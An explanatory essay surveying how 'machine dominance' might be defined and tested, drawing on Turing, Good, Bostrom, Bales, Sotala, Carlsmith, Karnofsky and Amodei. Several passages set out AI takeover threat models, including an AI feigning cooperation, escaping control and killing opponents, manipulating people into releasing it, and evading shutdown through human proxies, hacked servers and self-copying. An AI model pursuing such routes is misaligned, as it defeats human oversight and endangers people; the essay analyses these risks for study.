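# Economic and political superiority as a threshold for machine dominance: how it is defined and tested

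## What it would mean for machines to be superior

Machine dominance is a hypothetical condition in which machines, rather than humans, determine most of the important outcomes in a society. One possible threshold for it is the point at which machines exceed humans in economic, political and scientific capacity. This criterion rests on an analogy between species. The Oxford Martin School (2014), introducing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that the fate of many animals now depends more on humans than on the animals themselves, and that the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on what a superintelligent machine did.

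The criterion could describe several different tests, because it does not specify what machines would have more of, or whom they would surpass. A machine can be more intelligent than a person without owning anything, or hold a fortune without making any decisions. A machine that outperforms every individual at some task may still do worse than a thousand people working together.

### Turing and Good

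In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) asked what would follow if people could build thinking machines. He thought the machines would soon outstrip human thought, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which contains a mock-treatise on how much faster machines advance than animals and plants.

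In another BBC talk of the same year, quoted at length in *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), Turing considered a different outcome, in which machines think better than people but do not take control. People might hold on to the upper hand, for example by cutting the machines' electricity whenever it mattered most, but the species would feel humbled all the same. Interpreters disagree about whether he was joking. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who guarded their own standing, and argues that Turing did believe such machines were possible. On either reading, Turing goes straight from machines thinking better to machines taking control, without explaining how they would gain it.

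The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, covered all three fields that the threshold names. Machines would take on the hardest problems of science, and human scientists might have to "take a back seat". In politics and economics, machines would have a smaller role as advisers. They could make useful suggestions, which would be needed because their success would have caused overpopulation, by ending disease, and unemployment, through cheap robots. Good ultimately wanted a single machine controlled by the United Nations. He added, tongue in cheek, that the advice would work provided it was sensible and came out of impressive-looking boxes, so its effect would depend on whether people accepted it.

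Good's better-known definition dates from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). As quoted by the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity* (2010), it describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this series of improvements an "intelligence explosion", and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000. His definition covers only intellectual activity, not money, political office or armies, and compares the machine with one person at a time.

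### Ability, resources and influence

A machine can be superior in capability, resources or influence. Capability is what it can do when it has the access and resources it needs. Resources are what it holds, such as money, computers, land or legal rights. Influence is how much its actions affect events.

Ability, wealth and political influence often go together in people, which may be why the criterion treats them as one. Able people tend to earn money, and money helps them get heard. Machines could have the ability without the wealth or influence, because their owners can keep the earnings and overrule the advice.

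The line between ability and resources is not sharp. Chalmers concedes in a note that one can describe a shortage of resources either as a circumstance that keeps a system from showing a capacity or as a sign that the system never had it. A program that could design a new drug if it had a laboratory, but has none, can be said either to have the capacity or to lack it. Defining capability as what a system can do when supplied with the resources settles the question by convention, but a finding about capability then does not show what the system can do in its actual circumstances.

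In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines that do not exceed human intelligence may still outdo people at tasks because they act faster and more precisely. People may understand what a machine did only long after it has finished, when their criticism comes too late to matter. Wiener concluded that human slowness alone could nullify human control. If he is right, a machine that is not superior in Good's sense could still shape outcomes that nobody can correct in time.

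### Superior to whom

The humans on the other side of the comparison form its comparison class, and writers on the subject have used at least three.

Good's 1965 definition and Chalmers's definitions all measure a machine against one person, the best individual human. Chalmers calls a system "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" if it exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

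The best organised group is a harder standard, since firms, laboratories and ministries do things that none of their members could do alone. Good wrote in 1962 that linked machines would have an advantage over human committees, whose members must communicate "via the slow medium of speech". This advantage comes from coordination, so a set of machines might have it even if each machine were no better than a competent committee member.

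Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the largest comparison class, describing a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". The word "biological" raises the question of whether humanity's tools count. Humanity has computers, weapons and by now a great deal of AI, and a machine that could outdo eight billion people without tools might not outdo the same people with them. If tools count, humanity also becomes more capable as AI improves, so long as people keep control of some of the systems.

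The machine side of the comparison is no easier to define. Good remarked that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". One copy of a program might be unable to compete with a large company even if a hundred thousand copies could. Whether machines have exceeded the company would then depend on whether the copies count as one machine or many.

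Suppose a program chooses trades for a pension fund and earns better returns, year after year, than any human trader. The program still owns nothing, because the money, the brokerage account and the computers all belong to the fund.

The program is superior in ability to the best single trader, so it has crossed an individual capability threshold, a level of ability set for one system. Whether it is superior to the best trading firm is an open question, because a firm has analysts, lawyers and software of its own, and a record against individuals is weak evidence of how the program would do against all of these combined. It is hard even to set up a contest between the program and all human investors with all their tools, because those investors make up most of the market in which it trades. In resources, the program ranks below anyone with even a small savings account.

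A trading program's influence depends on how funds use it. If a fund's trustees review each trade and can switch the program off, it has very little influence. But if a thousand other funds adopt it and their trustees stop checking its trades, its choices help decide which companies can raise money cheaply, even though it trades no better than before and still owns nothing. Measuring only the program's ability would miss this increase in influence.

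A society would be in a state of systemic dominance if machines settled most of its consequential outcomes in this way. Because systemic dominance is a property of the whole society, no test of a single program could establish it.

### Power-to and power-over

Influence needs a more precise description, because one can affect an outcome with or without controlling other people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) draws on an older literature to distinguish two senses of power. Power-to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions and so bring about a wide range of outcomes. Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. For example, a hermit with good tools has plenty of power-to but no power-over.

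Bales then describes three ways in which humans might lose out.

- **Domination** occurs when someone has illegitimate power over another. The word "illegitimate" matters. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their good, and it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them.
- **Incapacitation** is a loss of power-to, in particular of the capacity to build a decent life: to get food and shelter, form relationships and do things that seem worth doing.
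- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Rule by a human dictator would not count, since a human would still be deciding.

Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society on it, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People in that future can live well without anyone giving them orders, but they have no say in most of what civilisation becomes. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement, though he accepts that some readers would not call it disempowerment if humans can still make a good life. Of his three categories, disenfranchisement is the closest to systemic dominance.

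Bales takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit the view that a person who could control another at will already dominates them, even if they never exercise that control. He thinks the case for domination in this potential sense is fairly clear once capable and numerous AI systems run crucial military and economic systems and have used that position to gain wealth and political power, so he focuses on domination that AI systems actively exercise. Machine dominance would begin on Pettit's view when machines became able to control people, but on the active view only when they did so, which might be much later or never.

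### Does AI power mean human loss?

Much writing about AI takeover passes quickly from the claim that AI systems will gain power to the claim that humans will lose it. Bales reconstructs the simplest argument that would license the move:

1. Power has a dual nature: whenever one party gains it, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore others, plausibly including humans, will lose power.

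The argument is invalid because "power" changes meaning between the premises. The first premise is true of illegitimate power-over, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but it is false of power-to. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and the patients who recover can also do more.

The second premise, however, is about power-to. Its usual support is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means (money is the standard example) are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all tend to pursue them. This is a reason to expect AI systems to acquire the means of doing things, but not, by itself, a reason to expect them to acquire command over people. The first premise is false if "power" means power-to throughout, and the second lacks support if it means power-over.

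Bales does not conclude that people are safe. He offers two repairs, and each needs an extra premise about the world.

The first repair is to argue directly that AI systems would acquire power over humans. They might do so to use human labour, or to stop humans from shutting them down or building a rival. Whether this amounts to domination depends on the method. A rich AI system might simply hire people, which could leave them at least as free to arrange their lives as before. The argument is most straightforward if force works better than payment, but Bales sees reasons to doubt that it would. Countries often get more from trade than from war, because even the stronger side in a war suffers losses and can't be sure of winning. People attacked by an AI system would retaliate, using whatever AI they still controlled. If no system had a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for an advantage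 sufficient for complete world domination, people might also ally with some systems against others. But trade wouldn't necessarily prevent domination. Critics accuse human trade institutions of serving as instruments of power, and AI systems might use economic pressure in the same way.

This repair also requires AI capabilities to fall within a range that Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". Systems below it are too weak to gain power over people, and systems above it have little reason to seek that power because they have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Continuous growth in capabilities would take AI through the zone only if the zone exists, and it may not, because any system able to control people on a large scale may already be too capable to need them. Or the zone may exist only for a while, in which case people might be subdued and later left alone.

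A threshold of superiority assumes that the further machines pull ahead, the more surely they dominate. The zone fits this assumption poorly because, on this route, machines that pass a certain point have less reason to control anyone as their superiority grows.

The second repair drops the zone and starts from power-to. On this account, AI systems could harm people through how they acquire power-to or how they use it. Some ways of acquiring it leave others no worse off; a new mining technique can leave everyone with more metal. But theft deprives its victim, and an honest purchase deprives other people when easily obtained supplies are short. AI systems might also make the world less habitable for humans, even without any interest in what humans do. On this account, greater superiority does make matters worse, and people can be harmed even if they offer nothing and threaten nobody.

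How much worse depends on the systems' goals. Bales distinguishes narrowly scoped goals from broadly scoped ones, which extend over long times and large scales, and illustrates the difference with a stock-trading system. If the system's goal is to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make one trade, it needs few resources and gains little from controlling civilisation. If its goal is to make money, where more is always better and nothing limits when or how, then no quantity of resources is enough, and even slight human interference hinders it. The two systems could be equally good at trading, so a test of skill would not separate them, though the second gives far more ground for concern.

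Radical disempowerment therefore rests on several strong assumptions about goals. Some AI systems must be goal-driven, choosing actions because they promote a goal, and some of their goals must be broad in scope. Humans must lack enough control over those goals to make them compatible with human flourishing. Pursuing power must also help the systems achieve their goals. Bales adds assumptions about the systems' position: that they outperform humans at the relevant tasks, outnumber them, and are voluntarily given a good deal of power by them. Not every assumption on his list has to hold. For example, the Goldilocks zone matters only to the power-over argument, and many systems with modest goals might together strip people of resources.

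Bales allows that if Bostrom and others who fear takeover are right about these assumptions, the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong. In 2024 he judged the arguments for them speculative and the matter unsettled. He guessed that AI systems would not seek power insatiably, partly because people would act to reduce the risk. His analysis is conceptual, so it cannot show how likely any of this is, but it does show that even a finding that AI is far superior in ability would leave most of the argument for disempowerment still to be made. He considers only takeovers in which AI systems actively seize power, and leaves aside slower losses, such as a world grown too complex for people to steer. These belong with what other writers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them, without any seizure of power.

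### The three fields

The same ambiguities recur in each field the threshold names, because a machine may have the ability without the resources or influence. Economic superiority covers producing goods and services, trading and running firms better or more cheaply than people can. If resources are the measure, it also includes holding more of the income and capital. Political superiority covers persuading, negotiating, building coalitions, and planning and administering for states and armies. If influence is the measure, it also includes having the decisive say in what those states and armies do. Scientific superiority covers finding new knowledge and turning it into working technology, including the design of better machines, on which Good's intelligence explosion depends.

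## The view that machines dominate once they can outmatch humanity

Turing left a gap between machines that think better than people and machines that take control. One way to fill it is to suppose that machines could defeat humanity in any serious conflict. People would then keep their position only as long as the machines let them. Dominance would begin, much as on Pettit's view, when machines became able to win, even if no conflict ever broke out.

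Proponents of this view disagree about what would put machines in a position to win. Bostrom's threshold is one system's lead over everyone else. Later writers set a lower threshold, either an advantage that could cause a catastrophe or skill at the kinds of work that bring power. Holden Karnofsky argues that machines no cleverer than people could win by outnumbering them.

### One system far ahead of its rivals

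Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as one, technological or otherwise, that is sufficient for world domination. Its holder could form what he calls a singleton, a single agency that makes decisions for the world and is strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, separates whether a project will gain the advantage from whether it will use it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use it, partly because people dislike risk. For example, a government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of world rule or its own destruction, but a machine that cared only about the expected result might accept.

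A project has the advantage when it is far enough ahead of other projects in capability. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were only a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a short lead could be decisive depends on how fast AI is improving. If two projects follow the same path L weeks apart and capability doubles every d weeks, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. With a 26-week lead, the ratio is about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and 2^26, or about 67 million, if it doubles every week. This is why so much of the argument depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. The outcome also depends on how quickly ideas leak to rivals and whether governments regulate the leader or seize its gains.

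Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a guest contribution for Grace's reading group, doubts that the gap would get large enough. New technologies usually spread. A small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it normally earns more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A 1,000-fold increase would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

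Under the doubling formula, a factor of 10,000 requires a little over 13 doublings. A team six months ahead would need its capability to double about every two weeks, and a team three years ahead about every twelve weeks. These figures assume that productivity rises in step with capability, which favors the leader. Christiano calls a jump of this size conceivable but unlikely.

A commenter in the same discussion replied that world domination does not require half the world's economy. A project could aim at a narrower target, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere, or it could steal what others produce. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which also needs large investments in people and equipment. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's. But he allowed that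 if the importance of some resource changed abruptly, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. AI research capacity might be such a resource, although the change would have to be fast and catch most people by surprise.

### Bostrom's superpowers

A system needs particular skills to turn a lead into control. Bostrom lists six, which he calls superpowers, and *Superintelligence 8*, the next part of the reading group, gives the use of each:

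- Intelligence amplification lets a system improve its own intelligence.
- Strategizing serves to reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation wins human support, and could persuade people to release a system from their control.
- Hacking gives access to other people's hardware, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research can produce weapons, surveillance or space transport.
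- Economic productivity earns the money that the rest of the plan needs.

The list of superpowers covers the last three fields of the general criterion, which are production, politics (as strategy and manipulation) and science. A system need not start with every superpower. One that was very good at AI research, for instance, might use that skill to build itself social skills. The list also omits many human abilities, so a system could have every superpower and still be poor at cooking or poetry.

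Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, including its tools. A system that could break into computers more skilfully than any human hacker would still lack the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, using their own software, could keep it out.

The threshold has to be relative because domination depends on what the other side can do. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since domination may require a position that nobody can successfully attack, now or later. A fixed score on a test of ability cannot show whether one side has pulled ahead, because everyone's AI could reach that score at the same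 pace.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a system that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself. At some point it becomes the main force behind its own improvement, which sets off an intelligence explosion and may give it any superpowers it still lacks. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative and escaping from human control if it needs to. It acts openly only in the final phase, which may begin with it killing its human opponents.

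The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, disputes the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size gave humans great power over nature. Davis replies that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might compare to a person as an elephant does to a mouse, and elephants do not rule mice despite having more brainpower. This reply weakens the analogy between species but not the argument from the list of superpowers, since a system that could outhack and outproduce the rest of civilisation would be powerful whether or not the analogy held. It does make it less obvious that a very intelligent system would have those skills.

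### When is an advantage decisive?

Bostrom defines a decisive advantage as one sufficient for domination, which is hard to observe until the domination happens. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale tries to make the advantage easier to judge by defining it as having both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else, without help, from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. He reasons that an actor who can do this will eventually dominate its rivals, even if it couldn't conquer them today.

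Including willingness in the definition departs from Bostrom, who leaves it out. Pimpale describes a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humans and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might be willing to use it and a democratic state would not, so the weapon could give the group a decisive advantage and the state none. On this account, anyone measuring a system's capability would also have to judge what its owner, or the system itself, would be willing to do.

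Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage even harder to achieve. Under mutually assured destruction, a state that suffers a first strike can strike back hard enough to make the attack pointless. Pimpale argues that a decisive advantage must break at least one of the conditions this deterrence depends on. The attacker could destroy the enemy's missiles and submarines or kill the leaders who would order retaliation. It could also protect its own population with shelters or missile defence, or it might not care about the punishment, as a terrorist or a dictator might not. An AI system that valued nothing in any country's cities would fit that last case, though it might still care about the data centres it ran on.

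Pimpale also reports doubts about whether intelligence could deliver such an advantage quickly. A new weapon may need physical experiments, large amounts of power and slow integration into existing forces, and secrets may leak to rivals in the meantime. He thinks development along the lines of today's large language models points to a takeoff lasting months to years, in which several projects advance together and none gets a massive lead. States that believed a rival was about to gain the advantage would also have a strong incentive to sabotage its data centres first.

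If a capability still works after its owner reveals it, the evidence that the owner has crossed this line would be political. Rivals would give up their advanced projects because they could not resist a demand to do so, possibly without any fighting. A capability that works only while it is secret, such as a hidden swarm of drones, would offer no comparable evidence, and outsiders might first learn of it when it is used. They could measure a project's lead and skills well before either point, but these are only inputs to the advantage, and Christiano and Bostrom disagree about how the inputs relate to the advantage.

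### Catastrophe without world domination

An AI system that destroyed itself while wiping out humanity would not have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because it would not end up ruling anything. To cover such cases, Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, uses the term major strategic advantage for an advantage, technological or otherwise, that is large enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. A catastrophe in his sense seriously harms people's well-being worldwide and kills at least ten million of them.

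This lowers the threshold for ability as well as for outcome. Sotala argues that people worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have the cognitive capabilities needed to take over the world, so a system with only those capabilities should worry them just as much. He calls these crucial capabilities and focuses on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. A system might be superhuman in one of these and unimpressive at other tasks. Some positions don't require even that, since whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

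The level at which a crucial capability becomes dangerous depends on the defences against it. The same skill in designing pathogens poses a major risk to a world with poor vaccines and surveillance, and perhaps a modest one to a world with good ones. Sotala's threshold is therefore relative too, although it is measured against the defenders in one field at a time rather than the whole of civilisation.

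Sotala's second point is that a system able to gain a decisive advantage may have reason to act before it has one. Suppose two systems could each dominate the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act when its overall chance of success is best, even if that chance is slim. In one of his scenarios, which he calls the wars of the desperate AIs, many weak and badly designed systems turn on humanity because each expects that a stronger rival would otherwise beat it. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them, and no machine ends up dominant.

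That scenario meets Sotala's threshold but not Bostrom's. This is a real weakness in Sotala's threshold as a test of machine dominance, because being able to kill ten million people does not mean being able to govern anyone. Terrorists and negligent governments could also have that capacity. The weaker threshold does, however, draw attention to catastrophes that could lead to worse ones. Sotala notes that a catastrophe could disrupt institutions and make long-term planning harder, which would make it easier for a later system to do more harm.

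His threshold is also easier to test. Researchers can compare a system's skill in biology or hacking with the defences in place, without first working out how anyone would take over the world. But such a test would find a risk of catastrophe, and only the disaster itself would directly prove that the risk was as large as the definition requires.

### Skill at the tasks that bring power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines an AI system as having "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at certain tasks that, done at a high level, bring significant power in today's world. These tasks include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war and politics. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together, and it should be able to automate the tasks almost fully.

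Carlsmith's definition is the closest in this family to the criterion of economic, political and scientific superiority. It is also an individual capability threshold, because it compares a system with the best humans rather than the best organisations. Evaluators could show that a system had crossed this threshold by giving it and leading experts the same research, engineering and strategy problems, provided the evaluators could agree on which tasks bring power.

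That proviso matters because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, which skills bring which powers can change dramatically as society and technology change. If any firm can rent excellent strategic advice for a few dollars, being able to give it no longer brings much power. A system could therefore pass a test built from tasks that brought power in 2021 after those tasks had become cheap and ordinary.

He intends the threshold to be roughly necessary for danger, not sufficient, so it errs on the side of including systems that might not be threatening even in large numbers. "I have yet to hear a good capability threshold that is both," he writes in a note, and he doubts that one exists. If someone wants more precision, he prefers the point at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, though he thinks AI could disempower people before then.

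Ability is only the first part of Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe. The systems must also plan in pursuit of objectives and understand what power would do for them. Some must seek power in ways their designers did not intend, and humanity must fail to stop them. In 2021 he gave a probability of about 65% that systems with the required ability, planning and awareness would be feasible by 2070, and about 5% that all these conditions would be met and lead to existential catastrophe by then. These figures imply a chance of roughly one in thirteen that such systems, once feasible, would lead to that outcome. He raised the overall figure to more than 10% in 2022. These are one person's rough judgements, as he stresses, but they show that someone who takes the danger seriously can still doubt that superior ability would lead to human disempowerment.

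Whether a system gains power depends on the opposition it faces as well as its own capability. Carlsmith expects a world with such systems to have much better ways to detect and restrain them, including other AI. A system could far outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best human groups equipped with the best technology. To improve itself, it might need computers it could not get or physical experiments that take time. Building factories or new chips would be hard to do unnoticed.

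Carlsmith also says he would regard the human position as tenuous, however many systems are involved, if two conditions held. Nearly all the most capable systems would be seeking power in unintended ways, and those systems would drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. He compares humans in that position to chimpanzees, who have lost out to humans even though no single human or institution rules the world. Economists could in principle measure the second condition, but excellent test results would not establish it, because it concerns control as well as skill.

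### Better than the best human groups

If the best organised groups are the real opponents, the definition could use them as the benchmark. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. People with this skill tend to be leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen. The skill includes predicting how individuals and groups will behave, persuading people, delegating to them and building coalitions. It also requires planning and gathering resources over years, and adjusting when circumstances change.

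The author thinks that existential risk from AI agents will come no sooner than strategically human-level agents, and probably soon after them. When someone creates a strategically superhuman agent, either its goals must be compatible with human interests or people must be able to model and limit its capabilities. If neither safeguard is in place, humanity has lost from the day the agent exists, and humans are from then on "more like pawns than players". The threshold is therefore a point of no return, which might come years before anyone saw machines in charge.

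Outmatching humanity does not require general intelligence. An agent that cannot solve a Rubik's cube with robot hands can pay a person to do it. Conversely, the post says a system might improve itself very quickly at AI research but remain a mediocre strategist, because it would have learned about people without interacting with them. The author finds that combination implausible but possible.

Readers raised two basic difficulties in the comments with any threshold that compares machines with human groups. One reader asked what happens when the human groups use AI. If their tools count, the bar rises as AI improves, and machines might never cross it "even as AI gets arbitrarily powerful". If the tools do not count, an agent could cross the bar and still lose to people who have them. The author accepted that the bar moves and saw nothing odd in it, since human strategic capacity has always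 changed. Crowdfunding, for example, made new kinds of coordination possible.

The reader then pointed out that if the bar moves, humans could avoid being outmatched by keeping human groups ahead of AI indefinitely. The author agreed in principle but had little hope of it working. Most things that make human groups better strategists are also available to AI agents, which can copy a good strategy or use the same tools. The exceptions would be changes to people themselves, such as brain-computer interfaces. If this is right, giving people better AI tools helps both sides, and humans stay ahead only if they retain something the agents cannot copy. Legal ownership might be one such thing, though nobody in the exchange mentioned it.

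A second reader raised the other difficulty, which concerned resources. He imagined making a small agent on a laptop, with neither compatible goals nor enforced limits and with little money to spend. It would achieve little, and humanity would plainly not have lost. The author replied that the definition is about action in an actual situation, not reasoning, so an agent sealed inside a simulation has no strategic power, and one on a laptop would count only if it had the resources to rival the most strategically capable human groups. The reader was not fully satisfied. He granted that an agent with superhuman strategy and ten billion dollars could do "a fair bit of damage", but said that even the most strategically capable groups of people are not all that powerful without a great deal of money.

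This reply preserves the definition by requiring a strategically superhuman agent to already have the access and resources it needs, which a merely capable system may lack. Passing the threshold is therefore a much better sign of power but less useful as a forecast, because by the time an agent visibly rivals the best-resourced groups, much of what people feared has already happened. To confirm that an agent had passed the threshold, an observer would need to see it outperform leading firms, armies or parties over several years. A shorter contest with equal budgets would show strategic skill, but the observer would still have to ask whether anyone was about to give the agent such a budget outside the contest.

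### Outnumbered by machines of ordinary ability

All the thresholds so far require machines to have extraordinary skills. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, accepts that a vastly superior system could win, but argues that people would have a problem even if AI systems were only about as able as humans, because the systems could outnumber humanity and command more resources. He uses "defeat" to mean that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", not merely misled.

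To concentrate on whether AI could win, Karnofsky puts aside the question of why it would attack. He asks readers to suppose that, for some reason, people keep designing systems with human-like research and planning abilities that coordinate to overthrow humanity. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Training the first human-level system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it.
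2. Its developer can therefore use the same computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies can earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so their number can grow into the billions.
4. A coordinated population of that size, with skills like those of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders, could gather enough resources and military technology to overpower civilisation.

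Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the machines by switching off the servers, and much of his essay is about how the machines might get around this. They would need at least one place where they could safely run computers and build equipment. They might pay or threaten human allies to buy the property, so that its legal owners were people. They might instead exploit security holes in a company's servers and use them for their own ends while appearing to work hard for the company. If people had already put AI in charge of drones or other weapons, the machines could use them to defend a site.

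He also does not expect people to get a clear warning. Revolutions have warning signs too, but a population can go from peace to fighting quickly once it sees a chance to act together. Until AI systems had such a chance, they would mostly behave well, which would lead people to use more of them. In his view, restricting AI to a small fraction of the world's computers would not remove the danger, because a single escaped system could copy itself onto rented or hacked machines. Carl Shulman, another researcher, calls the unused hardware "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

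This version avoids Christiano's objection to Bostrom. Christiano expects AI technology to spread through the world before any project gets far enough ahead to dominate it. In Karnofsky's view, this spread would not protect humans, because it increases the number of AI systems, and the outcome depends on how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. Rival companies and governments would each have AI, but if their systems cooperated with one another, the balance of power between the owners would not matter.

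Karnofsky's argument requires billions of AIs to share a goal and act on it together. He assumes that they can and says little about how, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Grace had already noted in her discussion of Bostrom that all the copies of an AI program could together surpass humanity's joint efforts without having a decisive strategic advantage, because they might not form one strategic unit. Different people would control different copies, as usually happens with a technology. Copies of one program might cooperate more easily than strangers do, since they reason alike. Yet a copy that works for a bank and a copy that works for the bank's regulator have different instructions, and the number of copies doesn't show whether they would follow those instructions or a common goal in a conflict.

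Karnofsky puts the threshold at the point where human-level AI systems have a population and resources comparable to humanity's and could coordinate against it. Observers could establish the population and resources by counting, given a test of whether one system can do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Establishing whether the systems could coordinate against humanity would require evidence about how they behave towards one another and whether people could still shut them down.

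### The arithmetic of copies

The count begins with two quantities. Computing work comes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Let T be the number of FLOP that a developer uses to train a system and r the number of FLOP per second needed to run one copy at human speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the training budget would pay for

T ÷ (r × 3.15 × 10^7)

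years of work by single copies, or copy-years. Karnofsky uses T = 10^30 and r = 10^14. The division gives 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million copy-years, which he rounds to 300 million. On his figures that is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population of some five billion.

Both inputs are guesses drawn from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run the AI is a tenth of the report's central estimate. His training figure is about ten times the report's central estimate of the computing power available for one training run in 2036. It is also close to the 30th percentile of what a run would need under one of the report's shorter-horizon assumptions. He chose the figures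 to describe a world in which powerful AI arrives early, and says the report's central assumptions would produce more copies.

The result is directly proportional to each input. The first row of the table below uses Karnofsky's figures, and the other rows change one or both. The smaller training run is hypothetical.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Running cost of one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies that could work for one year |
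|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | about 320 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | about 32 million |
| 10^27 | 10^14 | about 320,000 |
| 10^27 | 10^15 | about 32,000 |

If the training run were a thousand times smaller, the number of AI copies would fall from the population of a large country to the staff of a very big company. Those copies might still make up a formidable organisation, but they would not outnumber humanity, and Karnofsky's argument would then depend on its third step, in which the copies earn enough to multiply. The supply of chips and electricity limits that step, so its speed is a further guess.

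Copy-years also don't measure how many copies could run at once. If the training run lasted three months, the same computers could run four times as many copies at once as the yearly figure, or about 1.3 billion with Karnofsky's inputs, as long as they ran nothing else. Running each copy at ten times human speed would cut this number to a tenth if the computing power needed rises in proportion to speed.

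The calculation assumes that a copy running at r operations per second does the work of a person. This assumption is the least certain input, and it does not appear in the formula. If a copy can do only half of a scientist's job, 300 million copies are not equivalent to 300 million scientists, and adding more copies will not get the other half done. The copies would also share the same blind spots, so they might not disagree and catch one another's errors the way 300 million people do.

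### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that combines large numbers with superior ability. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine that such a country appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027, and that they had to assess the situation as the national security adviser of a major state. The country has perhaps 50 million inhabitants, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. They can also act faster, because AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans.

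Amodei answers that the situation would clearly be dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that he compares it with the national security threats of the past century, without saying which ones. According to Fortune, he bases his date on a prediction that by about 2027 AI computing clusters will be large enough to run millions of instances, each at superhuman speed. He presents the figure of fifty million as part of the thought experiment.

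The copies formula gives a rough estimate of the compute that figure would require. If each copy uses 10^14 FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumes, 50 million copies at human speed need 5 × 10^21 FLOP per second, or about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP over a year. That is roughly a sixth of his imagined training run. This is at best a lower estimate, because a copy more capable than any Nobel laureate may need much more compute than one with ordinary human skills. It also depends on the guess about r.

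A country is a useful comparison because security advisers already know to ask how strong a country is, what it wants and who gives it orders. Amodei leaves the second question open: the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. If they obey, the third question matters most, because whoever commands the country would hold its power. The rest of humanity might then face a human ruler with AI systems it could not defeat. Bales would not count that as humanity's disenfranchisement, and it would not be machine dominance either, whatever it meant for everyone else.

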